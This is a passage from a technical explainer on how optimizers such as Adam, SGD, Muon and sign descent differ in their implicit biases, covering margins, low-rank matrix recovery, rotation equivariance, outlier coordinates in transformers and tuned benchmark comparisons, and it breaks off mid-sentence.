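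Large language models are further from the theory, because they do not fit their training text perfectly and their weights need not grow forever. Weight decay also limits the growth. In AdamW, a weight that always moves in the same direction stops growing when the decay cancels the step, at a size of about η/κ. With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a per-step decay of κ = 0.00001, no weight gets much beyond 100. Xie and Li showed in 2024 that if AdamW without epsilon converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under such a cap on the largest weight. This result does not require separable data, so the link between Adam and the ℓ∞ norm may hold even where the margin theorems do not apply, though the result covers only the same idealized Adam.

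### Does a larger margin mean better test accuracy?

A margin describes the training data, and what it implies for new data depends on how new examples differ from the training examples. Each kind of margin measures how much an input has to change before the classifier changes its answer. The ℓ2 margin measures this change by ordinary Euclidean distance, while the ℓ∞ margin of the weights uses the sum of the absolute changes in all the entries of the input.

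In the example, the training point (1, 2) is 2.24 from the boundary of GD's classifier and 2.12 from the boundary of Adam's. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes to the entries, the point is 2.5 from GD's boundary and 3 from Adam's. Adam's classifier is thus safer if new inputs differ from old ones by a large error in a single entry, and GD's is safer if the errors spread over both entries in proportion to the weights. Neither margin determines the correct label for (3, −2), which is at least 4 away from both training points.

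Margins can also be large when there is nothing to learn. Zhang and colleagues gave their 50 random points random labels. Adam and GD each maximized its own type of margin, but neither classifier could do better than guessing on new points with random labels.

Whether the differences between margins explain differences in test accuracy on real tasks is an open question. Gronich and Vardi ask in which settings an informed choice of optimizer would improve generalization, and Fan and colleagues ask when the solution with the largest ℓ∞ margin generalizes better than solutions that maximize other margins. Fan and colleagues also suggest that Adam's preference for the ℓ∞ margin may help when a few classes are common and many are rare, as with words in a text, but they don't test this.

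## Recovering a hidden matrix: what Adam's dependence on coordinates changes

In the two-weight examples, GD and Adam reached different solutions, and the training data gave no way to tell which was right. In matrix sensing, the correct answer is known. The experimenter picks a hidden matrix, gives the optimizer some measurements of it, and compares the fitted matrix with the original.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, ran nine optimizers on such a problem. The hidden matrix X is 40 by 40, so it has 1,600 entries, but its rank is 3, meaning that only three of its singular values are nonzero. Specifying such a matrix takes 231 numbers. Singh provided 462 measurements, each a sum of all the entries of X weighted by known random coefficients. With 462 equations for 1,600 unknowns, infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, and nearly all of them have rank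 40.

The model is

```
W = U Vᵀ
```

where U and V are 40-by-40 matrices of adjustable weights that start as random numbers of about 0.001 in size. This model can represent every 40-by-40 matrix, and its loss, the mean squared error on the measurements, contains no reward for low rank. Singh trained each run until the loss fell below 10⁻⁷ and then computed the recovery error, which is the size of W − X divided by the size of X. A perfect recovery scores 0, and a matrix of zeros scores 1.

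### Why gradient descent grows large singular values first

The smallest model of this form has one weight in each factor, so that w = u·v, and a target s. With the loss ½(uv − s)², the gradient for u is v·(w − s) and the one for v is u·(w − s), so growth speeds up with size, as it did for the squared weights in the two-weight example. If u and v start equal and GD takes very small steps, w follows

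```
dw/dt = 2 w (s − w)
```

While w is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so a component with a larger target grows faster. Suppose the target has two components of size 2 and 1 that do not interact, and all weights start at 0.001. When the first component has reached 99% of its target, the second has reached only 1.4% of its own. The ordering depends on a small start, because if the weights start at 0.1, the second component is already at 59% by then.

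The same thing happens when only measurements of the matrix are available. While W is near zero, the gradient with respect to W hardly changes, and W grows fastest along the gradient's largest singular direction. Once growth in that direction no longer reduces the error, the remaining error determines which direction grows next. GD stops when W fits the measurements, so any direction that has not grown by then stays close to zero. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) showed that, under some assumptions, GD with tiny steps and a tiny initialization is equivalent to a greedy procedure for symmetric matrices. The procedure fits a matrix of rank 1 until it can improve no further, then allows rank 2, and so on until the matrix fits the data.

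More layers strengthen the effect. For a product of N matrices, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that each singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N) times the component of the loss gradient along its singular direction. When those components are equal, a singular value 100 times larger than another grows 100 times as fast with two factors and about 460 times as fast with three. With a single matrix the two grow equally fast, so the bias toward low rank comes from combining GD with the product form.

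On separable data, GD favors the solution with the largest ℓ2 margin. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that GD on factored matrices, from a small enough start, would find the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues tested this on 100-by-100 matrices with some entries hidden. The conjecture held when many entries were visible. When few were visible, GD reached matrices with a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm matrix. Effective rank measures roughly how many independent directions a matrix uses. Li and colleagues later constructed a counterexample to the conjecture, so describing which directions grow first is more accurate than naming any single norm.

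Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, removes this ordering because all weights grow at the same speed. In the example with targets 2 and 1 and η = 0.001, the weaker component reaches its target after about 1,000 steps and the stronger one after about 1,400.

### A rotation that changes the weights but not the matrix

The columns of U and V act as hidden coordinates that link the two factors, and the choice of these coordinates is arbitrary. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Then

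```
(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = U Q Qᵀ Vᵀ = U Vᵀ
```

The pairs (U, V) and (UQ, VQ) represent the same W and have the same loss, and their gradients also differ by the rotation Q. An optimizer is equivariant if rotating the starting weights by Q rotates the weights at every later step by Q, so that both starting points give the same W throughout training. GD is equivariant because each step only subtracts a multiple of the gradient.

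Adam's updates depend on the choice of hidden coordinates. Suppose one row of U has the gradient (4, 3). In its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size and moves the row along (1, 1). In hidden coordinates rotated so that the same gradient reads (5, 0), Adam moves the row along (1, 0), which is (0.8, 0.6) in the original coordinates. The directions differ because Adam scales its steps using the squared gradient entries, which do not rotate with the gradient. Applying the same rotation to (16, 9) does not give (25, 0). The only rotations or reflections that leave Adam's updates unaffected are those that just reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

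If Adam instead divides the updates to all entries of both factors by one shared number, the root mean square of the gradient entries, it becomes equivariant. In the example, that number is 3.54 in either coordinate system. Singh proves that with very small steps, GD with a shared divisor follows the same path as plain GD, only at a different speed, and confirms in experiments that shared-scale Adam also approaches GD's solution.

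Muon is equivariant too, even with the five-round polynomial that real software uses, because it alters only the singular values of an update, which a rotation doesn't change. Steepest descent under a norm is equivariant if rotating the hidden coordinates leaves that norm unchanged. The ℓ2 and spectral norms meet this condition, but the ℓ∞ norm does not.

### Nine optimizers in two groups

Singh's test sorted the nine optimizers into two groups in advance. The equivariant group contains GD, shared-scale Adam, Muon and Shampoo, which multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. The coordinate-wise group contains Adam, RMSProp, Adafactor, and the sign-based methods signum and Lion. RMSProp is essentially Adam without the average of the gradient itself, and Adafactor saves memory by estimating the squared gradients from row and column averages.

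Each optimizer ran on the same three random seeds. The table gives each optimizer's mean recovery error at the learning rate where that error was lowest, counting only learning rates at which the optimizer fitted the measurements.

| Optimizer | Equivariant? | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| GD | yes | 0.131 | 4.5 |
| Shared-scale Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |
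| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 7.0 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.6 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 | 10.7 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.4 |

The worst run of an equivariant optimizer had an error of 0.313, which is still lower than the 0.337 of the best run of a coordinate-wise one. All of these networks fit the measurements, but they compute different functions.

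Selecting learning rates by recovery error uses the hidden answer, which nobody has in practice. Singh therefore also reports the errors across learning rates. Adam's stays between 0.56 and 0.58 at all five rates tested from 0.0003 to 0.03, so tuning the rate does not rescue it. GD and shared-scale Adam are much more sensitive:

| Learning rate | GD | Shared-scale Adam | Adam | Muon, with cosine decay |
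|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.113 | 0.256 | 0.570 | 0.915 |
| 0.01 | 0.131 | 0.357 | 0.573 | 0.748 |
| 0.03 | 0.437 | 0.493 | 0.581 | 0.000 |

At a learning rate of 0.03, GD still fits the measurements but recovers the matrix no better than Lion does at its best. The separation between the groups therefore depends on well-chosen learning rates, and GD can lose most of its advantage without one.

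### How much of the error comes from the coordinates

Adam differs from shared-scale Adam only in its denominator, so Singh could move gradually from one to the other by raising Adam's denominator to a power p and the shared one to the power 1 − p. With the best learning rate for each p, the recovery error fell steadily from 0.570 to 0.201 and the effective rank from 14.5 to 5.4 as p fell from 1 to 0. The error also fell steadily at four of the five fixed learning rates. The exception was the largest, 0.1, where recovery was poor at both p = 1 and p = 0.

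This shows that separate scaling causes the error, but separate scaling both makes the run depend on the hidden coordinates and gives weak directions relatively large steps. To distinguish these effects, Singh gave each row of U and V its own denominator, shared by all entries of the row. This version is equivariant because a rotation of the hidden coordinates mixes entries only within rows, but it still scales different rows differently. Its error was 0.461. Removing the dependence on the hidden coordinates closed about 30% of the gap between Adam and shared-scale Adam, and closing the rest also required removing the uneven scaling.

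In another control, Singh started Adam from rotated copies of the same weights, on twelve problems with four random rotations each. The fitted matrices changed by 33% of their size on average, although they all fitted the measurements. Reordering the hidden coordinates and flipping signs moved the starting weights just as far but changed the result only by rounding error. Rotation barely changed the average recovery error, which went from 0.544 to 0.537. Random starting weights have no preferred direction, so no choice of hidden coordinates can be better than another on average. The arbitrary coordinates influence which wrong matrix Adam finds, but its high average error comes mainly from the way it speeds up weak directions.

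Equivariance alone does not guarantee good recovery either. Singh built an equivariant method that evens out the growth of the singular values by rescaling each factor's gradient using the other factor. Its error was 0.609, worse than Adam's.

### Exceptions, and what the schedule does

Muon, signum and Lion, like sign descent in the two-weight regression, settle on a precise fit only if the learning rate decays. Singh gave them a cosine schedule, so the schedule might have produced the grouping. But when all nine optimizers used a cosine schedule, they split into the same two groups. GD's error stayed at 0.131 and Adam's at 0.573. RMSProp needed the decay to fit the measurements at all, but its error was 0.527 with or without it.

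Signum, by contrast, reached the correct answer when the schedule was long enough, even though it is a coordinate-wise optimizer. With a starting learning rate of 0.003 and a cosine decay, its error was 0.445 when the decay lasted 20,000 steps, 0.054 when it lasted 40,000, and 0.000 when it lasted 60,000. Changing only the length of the schedule therefore changed which matrix the run found. On larger problems, with matrices from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256, signum recovered the hidden matrix almost exactly in every run with 40,000 steps. Singh does not have an explanation. One possibility was that the momentum comes to consist of a single direction, but the largest component of the signed updates accounted for only 10 to 24% of their squared size. The success also required a large starting rate and a hidden matrix of exactly rank 3.

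Shampoo is an exception in the other direction, since it did worse than Adam at four of five sizes on the larger problems. Shampoo adds a constant, called damping, to its rescaling matrices, and Singh got this result with the constant at 1 for all problem sizes. GD, shared-scale Adam and Muon still had lower average error than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor at every size.

Muon's result depends on how one selects its learning rate. The rate that fits the measurements in the fewest steps is 0.003, the smallest one tested. At that rate, Muon's error is 0.915, close to that of a matrix of zeros. Under this selection rule, only eight of the nine optimizers fall into the predicted group.

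Muon's score is also near-perfect only when the hidden matrix has exactly rank 3. Singh added a weak remainder spread over all the other directions. Muon, which in its ideal form grows every singular value at the same speed, had lower error than GD until this remainder reached about 4% of the matrix's squared size. With a remainder of 12%, the errors were 0.549 for GD, 0.580 for Muon and 0.685 for Adam.

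### Real matrices

Real data rarely have exactly low rank. Singh took four hyperspectral images, which record each pixel in a hundred or more colour bands, and turned each into a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per band. Singh used each optimizer to fit a random subset of the entries and predict the rest, then compared the fitted matrices at equal training loss so that a slower optimizer would not look different merely because it had fitted less.

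As a baseline, two GD runs with different learning rates ended 0.002 to 0.023% apart, relative to the size of the matrix. Shared-scale Adam moved steadily closer to GD's matrix as its learning rate shrank from 0.003 to 0.000001, and ended within 0.06% of it. Adam's distance from GD's matrix stopped shrinking and was still 5 to 18% at the smallest rate. So Adam does not become a slow version of GD at tiny learning rates, and tuning the rate does not remove the difference between the functions they learn.

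It is less clear which function predicts the hidden entries better. When Singh selected the learning rates by training loss alone, GD had lower error in all four comparisons on two of the images. On the Indian Pines image, at the lower of two sampling densities, GD's error was 0.0151 and Adam's was 0.0263. Most of this advantage vanished when Singh instead selected each optimizer's rate by its error on the hidden entries. Across four images at two densities each, Adam was then clearly better in three of eight cases, by 6.5 to 11%, and the other five showed no clear difference. GD's preference for low rank gives it a large advantage when the true matrix has rank 3, but on these images a tuned Adam did as well or better.

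### Attention heads have the same symmetry

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain products of weight matrices of the same kind. An attention head decides how strongly each position in a text draws on each other position. Its score for positions i and j is

```
x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j
```

where x_i and x_j are the positions' current vectors and W_Q and W_K are weight matrices, known as query and key. Only their product affects the score, so rotating both matrices together leaves every output unchanged.

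Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function, except that one member of each pair had randomly rotated heads. Both learned addition modulo 47, in which sums wrap around after 46, from the same data in the same order. With SGD and shared-scale Adam, the two networks matched up to rounding error throughout training. With Adam, their outputs separated at the first step, by about ten thousand times as much as when Singh only perturbed the weights by 10⁻⁷. After 1,500 steps, the products of the query and key matrices differed by 56%. Muon's pairs also drifted apart eventually, but its slightly perturbed pairs drifted equally far, so numerical instability accounts for the drift.

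The two networks trained with Adam ended up within 0.23 percentage points of each other in accuracy, but their outputs on unseen inputs differed substantially. In a larger test on text, the difference had modest consequences. Singh undid the rotation as well as possible and averaged the weights of each pair. Averaging raised the loss by 0.052, compared with 1.72 for two networks with unrelated starting weights. When the pair shared the first 100 training steps before the rotation, the 0.052 increase almost disappeared.

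### Outsized coordinates in language models

Adam's dependence on coordinates also shows up in trained language models. For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and in trained models a few of its coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than the others. This is unexpected because every layer reads from the stream and adds to it through its own adjustable matrices. One could rotate the stream's coordinates, compensate in all the matrices and get exactly the same function, so no coordinate should matter more than another, and a strong signal should typically spread over many of them.

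Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, searched for the cause in a model with 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates per position. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached values above 6 in absolute size. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. If signals point in random directions, the values at one position should look like draws from a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same values.

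One possible cause of the outsized values was layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream and usually treats coordinates individually. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that gives the same result in any rotated coordinates. The model performed equally well, but the outsized values remained, and their distribution had, if anything, heavier tails.

Another possible explanation for the outsized values was finite precision. Computers round numbers, so it might help a model to keep large and small signals in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues first rotated a trained model, which changed its loss by less than the differences between random seeds. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one model, all layers used the same rotation. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the outsized values reappeared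 in the coordinates in which the layers did their computation. In another model, each read from and write to the residual stream had its own rotation, and the outsized values almost vanished. Both models reached the same loss as the original. So training does not need special coordinates, and the outsized values arise when many layers compute in the same ones.

That left Adam as the strongest remaining operation that treats coordinates individually. Elhage and colleagues blamed it only provisionally, because they had not trained a model without it. A later experiment did so with a 12-million-weight model that learned to write children's stories. SGD with momentum needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, and *S2D* (2026) cites this result as evidence that Adam's scaling causes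 the outliers.

This comparison isolates the optimizer well, at least for a small model. But kurtosis measures only whether large signals line up with single coordinates. A large signal spread evenly over all coordinates would also give a kurtosis of 3, so the experiment does not show that SGD prevents large signals in general.

Later work suggests that the architecture also contributes to outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers use outliers to rescale other signals during normalization. When the architecture provides another way to rescale them, models trained with Adam have much smaller values. Changing the optimizer can also work. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues replaced Adam with a method chosen to avoid special coordinates and trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens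 (word pieces) without the usual outliers. However, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon alone does not suppress them sufficiently.

The alignment with coordinates is a difference in internal implementation, since a rotated model gives the same outputs. But it makes large models harder to store and run with low-precision numbers, which engineers use to save memory, because a few huge values force a coarse scale on all the others.

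### When the coordinates carry meaning

In the matrix problem, the hidden coordinates are arbitrary, so Adam's dependence on them can't help on average. But each coordinate of input data may represent a measured quantity, and these coordinates can line up with the pattern to be learned.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found an advantage for Adam in such a case. They trained networks with one hidden layer to classify clusters of points. In two dimensions, one class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above and one below the middle. The best boundary bends around the left cluster. Training with GD produced a straight boundary, while training with Adam produced a bent one closer to the best.

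DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the same data by π/32, or 5.6 degrees. GD's boundary rotated with the data. Adam now also learned a straight line, but a worse one than GD's.

The signs of the gradient again explain the result. Before the rotation, hidden units that respond mostly to the upper right cluster get a different sign in the second coordinate from units that respond mostly to the lower one, so the units specialize and the boundary can bend. The rotation gives the large left-right difference between the classes a small component in the second coordinate. If this component outweighs the up-down difference, the gradient has the same pair of signs for every unit with the same output weight. Sign descent takes equal steps in both coordinates, even when the second gradient entry is much smaller than the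 first. All units then move along the diagonal (1, 1) or its opposite, and the boundary becomes the line x₁ = −x₂, whatever the angle of rotation.

DePavia and colleagues prove this for sign descent at any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees, provided the clusters are far enough apart relative to their spread. This condition is stricter for smaller angles, and the data in the 5.6-degree experiment do not meet it. Adam and sign descent still produced the predicted line in that experiment, and also when the networks had bias terms and a trainable output layer. The setting is artificial, with two input dimensions and a loss that keeps decreasing however large the outputs grow.

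As a remedy, they also tried sampling gradients at random weights before training, finding the main directions in which these gradients point, and using those directions as the new coordinates for the weights. Adam then learned a bent boundary at every angle, but only with an epsilon of 3 instead of 10⁻⁸. With an epsilon that large in the original coordinates, its boundary was nearly straight even on the unrotated data.

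Adam seems to train transformers faster in the ordinary coordinates of the weights than in randomly rotated ones. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) computed AdamW's updates in randomly rotated coordinates and then rotated the updates back. When the rotation mixed all the weights of the network, training slowed by 16% for a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights and by 96% for a transformer that classifies images. It hardly slowed for ResNet-50, an older type of image network. After the rotation, the squared-gradient averages were more alike across weights, so Adam scaled its updates more evenly and became more like SGD. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same unit did not slow training, and training was faster in coordinates based on the singular directions of each layer's gradient than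 in the ordinary ones.

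## SGD against Adam on standard tasks: does the difference survive tuning?

On the hyperspectral images, most of GD's advantage over Adam disappeared once Singh chose each learning rate by the error on the hidden entries. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether the same happens on standard tasks, such as classifying photographs and modelling text. Wilson and colleagues started the dispute by claiming that adaptive methods, which divide each weight's step by the size of its past gradients, generalize worse than SGD even when they reach the same or a lower training loss. Their evidence was a constructed problem and four experiments.

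### A problem built to make Adam fail

Each input in the constructed problem is a long list of features, most of them zero. The first feature equals the label, +1 or −1. The second and third are always 1. Every example also has private features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Examples labeled +1 have one private feature, and those labeled −1 have five. Only the first feature helps predict labels on new data. The model is linear, starts with all weights at zero, and minimizes the squared difference between its score and the label.

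Suppose the training set has six plus and four minus examples. At the start, the gradient has size 10 for the first feature, 2 for each constant feature (six minus four) and 1 for each private feature. GD moves the weights in these proportions, so it relies mainly on the first feature. Adam divides out these sizes, so it moves all weights by the same amount. Weights of equal size happen to fit these data exactly, so Adam stops there.

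| | Weight on first feature | Weight on each constant feature | Score of a new plus example | Score of a new minus example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.76 | 0.09 | +0.93 | −0.58 |
| Adam without epsilon | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 |

A new example's private features never occurred in training, so only the first three features affect its score. In Adam's solution, the two constant features together outweigh the informative one, so the classifier labels every new example plus. It misclassifies every minus example, and these can make up a share of the data arbitrarily close to half. GD's solution makes no errors on new examples, although both solutions fit the training data perfectly.

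The example proves that Adam can do far worse than GD, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The informative feature also has the largest gradient, which suits GD. If the signal were in features with small gradients, Adam's equal steps would help. The analysis also sets epsilon to zero, which critics later focused on.

### The experiments of 2017

Wilson and colleagues then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), a network that predicts the next character of *War and Peace*, and two parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences. For each optimizer they tried at least five learning rates, adding more whenever the best was the highest or lowest tried, and tuned how the rate decayed. They left momentum, epsilon and the other settings at their defaults, and ran each experiment from five random starting points.

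On CIFAR-10, SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. The adaptive methods were ahead early on, but after about 50 passes over the data SGD had the lower test error, although its training error was still higher. The best learning rate was 0.5 for SGD and 0.0003 for Adam.

The differences on text were smaller. SGD had the lowest test loss on *War and Peace*, with RMSProp close behind. On one parser, SGD's best score on held-out data was 91.24 out of 100 and Adam's was 91.11. Adam reached its score after 6 passes over the training data, while SGD needed 18 to match it. On the other parser, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out data. Tuning improved Adam over its defaults on every task, so a failure to tune Adam does not explain the result. But the tuning covered only the learning rate and its decay.

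### Adam with a large epsilon is SGD

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, replied that a fully tuned Adam should never lose to SGD, because Adam contains SGD as a special case. If ε is much larger than √v̂ for every weight, Adam's denominator √v̂ + ε is close to ε for all of them, and the step becomes

```
w ← w − (η/ε) m̂
```

When ε is much larger than the square root of Adam's running average of squared gradients, Adam divides every weight's update by roughly ε. It then behaves like SGD with momentum, with a step size of η/ε on the averaged gradient m̂. SGD usually sums past gradients instead of averaging them, which makes its momentum larger by a factor of 1/(1 − β₁), so the equivalent SGD learning rate is η(1 − β₁)/ε. To match SGD with a learning rate of 0.5 and momentum of 0.9, Adam therefore needs η = 5ε. Adam's correction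 for starting at zero enlarges m̂ in the first steps, but this difference shrinks to half a percent after 50 steps, and a suitable learning-rate schedule can cancel it.

Raising epsilon therefore moves Adam gradually toward SGD. If two weights have steady gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, they move equally fast with ε = 10⁻⁸. The first moves 10 times as fast as the second with ε = 0.01, 91 times as fast with ε = 1, and 100 times as fast in the limit, as under SGD. Epsilon also determines which margin Adam maximizes on separable data and affects Adam's instabilities late in training. The learning rate has to rise along with epsilon, or the weights hardly move, so a search that raises epsilon at a fixed learning rate will make large values look ineffective.

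The containment holds in one direction only, since no setting of SGD reproduces Adam's division. Even in that direction, a real search may never find the right epsilon. Choi and colleagues tested whether the containment holds in practice. They compared six optimizers on four main tasks, two with image networks called ResNets and one with a transformer language model. For each optimizer, they tuned all its settings and the learning-rate decay. They ran a wide search to find a promising region, then a final search of 50 or 100 runs inside it, and picked the run with the lowest validation error. For Adam, they searched over η/ε instead of η so that the two settings would not interfere.

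On every task, the more general optimizer matched or beat its special cases, within the error bars, but the size of the difference varied a lot. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, all six optimizers did about equally well. With the transformer, Adam reached a target error in 60% as many steps as momentum SGD and matched plain SGD's final result in a quarter as many steps. The best epsilon varied by ten orders of magnitude across the four tasks, and the best ImageNet result came from a variant of Adam with an epsilon of 9,475.

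Choi and colleagues also reran the disputed CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, Adam and RMSProp again did worse than SGD. When they also tuned momentum and epsilon, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. But the final search range for Adam's epsilon ran from a million to ten billion. With epsilon that large, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number, which makes it almost the same as SGD. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that Adam must do worse than SGD, but it does not show that dividing by gradient sizes is harmless on this task.

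In another run that is more informative on that point, they kept epsilon and the other settings at the 2017 values but replaced the original schedule, which halved the learning rate every 25 passes, with a linear decay whose length and end point they tuned. This change alone brought all four optimizers to the same test error within error bars. The division was still active, so the gap of two percentage points depended on the schedule as well as the optimizer.

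The rankings also changed on text. On *War and Peace*, SGD was slightly ahead of Adam when only the learning rate was tuned, but after full tuning Adam beat momentum SGD, which beat plain SGD. Choi and colleagues conclude that the choice of which settings to search may be the most important cause of the rankings in the literature. They did not vary the batch size, and warn that their findings apply to tuning with tens to hundreds of runs.

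Not everyone has the compute for so many runs. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?* that random search is a poor model of how people tune, because people stop a run as soon as they see it diverge. An optimizer with many bad settings therefore takes less compute to tune than random search suggests. They compared seven optimizers with Hyperband, a search method that stops bad runs early, and found in a small study that it resembled human tuning more closely than random search did. All seven were competitive on CIFAR. Adaptive methods were generally better on language, graph and reinforcement-learning tasks, but none of them was clearly the best.

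### Weight decay

The 2017 image experiment also contained a less visible handicap for Adam. The code implemented weight decay the older way, as a penalty in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.0005. For a weight of 0.1, the penalty adds 0.00005 to the gradient. SGD shrinks every weight of that size by the same amount, η × 0.00005. Adam divides the penalty's contribution by the typical size of the weight's gradients, so a weight with gradients around 0.01 shrinks by about η × 0.005, and one with gradients around 0.0001 by about η × 0.5. The penalty is a hundred times stronger for the second weight than for the first, so no single coefficient suits both.

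AdamW, which keeps weight decay outside the division, does not have this problem. A comparison of "Adam" with "SGD" can therefore depend on which kind of weight decay the software applies, even if all the numbers in the configuration are the same.

Theory suggests that Adam's weight decay is also harder to tune than AdamW's. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, analysed two-layer convolutional networks on image data and proved that the bound on effective weight decay is strictly lower for Adam than for AdamW, which would explain the difficulty. When each step used the full dataset, both optimizers reached solutions with poor test error even with proper weight decay, while small batches could bring the test error close to zero. Batch size also changed the solution that Adam learned in the linear classifiers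 studied by Baek and colleagues.

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) compares the final losses of each method's best tuned runs, and leaves weight decay out of its main experiments because it would confound the comparison. It notes that when batches contain close to one example, tuning Adam's β₁ and β₂ separately improves Adam and brings it closer to SGD. So the batch size, which Choi and colleagues held fixed, affects which optimizer looks better.

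### Mapping the gap instead of measuring it at one point

A single setting where SGD does not beat Adam refutes the general claim that it does, but is little evidence about other reasonable settings. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) borrows a method from psychology called multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat a study under many defensible choices and look at the whole spread of results.

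They returned to the CIFAR-10 experiment and varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and epsilon from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴. At each of 96 combinations they trained one network with SGD and one with Adam, using the same learning rate for both, and recorded the difference in test accuracy. They used a statistical model to estimate this difference at untested combinations and to select which ones to test next.

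SGD was ahead over most of the map, but Adam did better at learning rates below about 0.001. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap, and epsilon for almost none. Bell and colleagues conclude that the optimizer may make little difference to the final test error if the learning rate is appropriate, and that tuning epsilon is a poor use of a limited budget.

Their map is compatible with the results with large epsilons, because its largest epsilon is ten orders of magnitude below the smallest in Choi and colleagues' final range for Adam on this task. Much of the pattern also comes from comparing the two optimizers at the same learning rate. The best rates in the 2017 experiment were 0.5 for SGD and 0.0003 for Adam. The upper part of the map therefore compares well-tuned SGD with Adam taking steps that are far too large, and the lower part compares well-tuned Adam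 with very slow SGD.

On such a map, "SGD usually wins" means only that SGD wins in most of the chosen region, and a different range or scale for the axes would change that share. But the map does show how much a comparison at a single setting depends on that setting. On the same network and data, a paper that fixed the learning rate at 0.0003 would have reported the opposite winner from one that fixed it at 0.1.

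### Tuned optimizers in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks try to set the tuning rules in advance. AlgoPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a training algorithm takes to reach a fixed validation score on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports its first competition, which had 18 entries and about 4,000 training runs. Entrants could specify a range of settings, and each algorithm got five tries per task. The winner, a version of Shampoo, was on average 28% faster than a tuned Adam variant. No entry reached the target on all eight tasks, and only one reliably trained the ResNet on ImageNet to its target.

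*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter contest, in which each of 13 entries had to use one configuration for nine tasks. The winner was a version of AdamW that averages past weights instead of decaying the learning rate, and it reached the target on six tasks. The runner-up was nominally a newer optimizer that adds a slow running average of gradients. Its settings phased in that average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW.

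They also ran 100 random configurations each of several optimizers, and scored every run by its speed relative to the time budget, so that higher is better. The ranking depended on how much tuning they allowed:

| Optimizer | Best single configuration for all nine tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW with a look-ahead form of momentum | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |

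Muon is faster when each task can be tuned separately, but slightly slower otherwise. The learning rate was consistently one of the two most important settings. Under the AdamW variant, the best learning rates for two speech-recognition networks had almost no overlap, even though both networks were trained on the same recordings. Training length also matters. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison on language models by Wen and colleagues, in which Muon did best in short runs but two other matrix-based methods overtook it in longer ones.

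A good tuned score is also a poor guide to how an optimizer performs when the tuning is off. *OmniOpt* (2026) reran language models at one-fifth and five times each optimizer's best learning rate. Some optimizers with strong tuned results got much worse, while some that tolerated the change had weaker tuned results.

These benchmarks measure speed and final scores, and none of the 13 entries in the 2026 contest was SGD. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open question why Adam and Muon consistently outperform SGD on large language models. So Adam keeps its advantage on language models, although tuning removed the difference on CIFAR-10.

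### Equal error, different predictions

All these comparisons use only a network's loss or error rate. When tuning makes these equal, the networks can still compute different functions. The volatility forecasts of Cortesi and colleagues test this most directly, because the forecast errors were so close.

They trained each of the twelve combinations of architecture and optimizer 13 times. On average, the networks left between 57.5% and 59.1% of the variance in the target unexplained. A statistical test found no difference in average error for 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations. Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence of equality, so they also tested whether the average errors differed by less than half a percentage point. The data supported this for 31 of the pairs.

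They then compared the predictions directly with each other, using the distance

```
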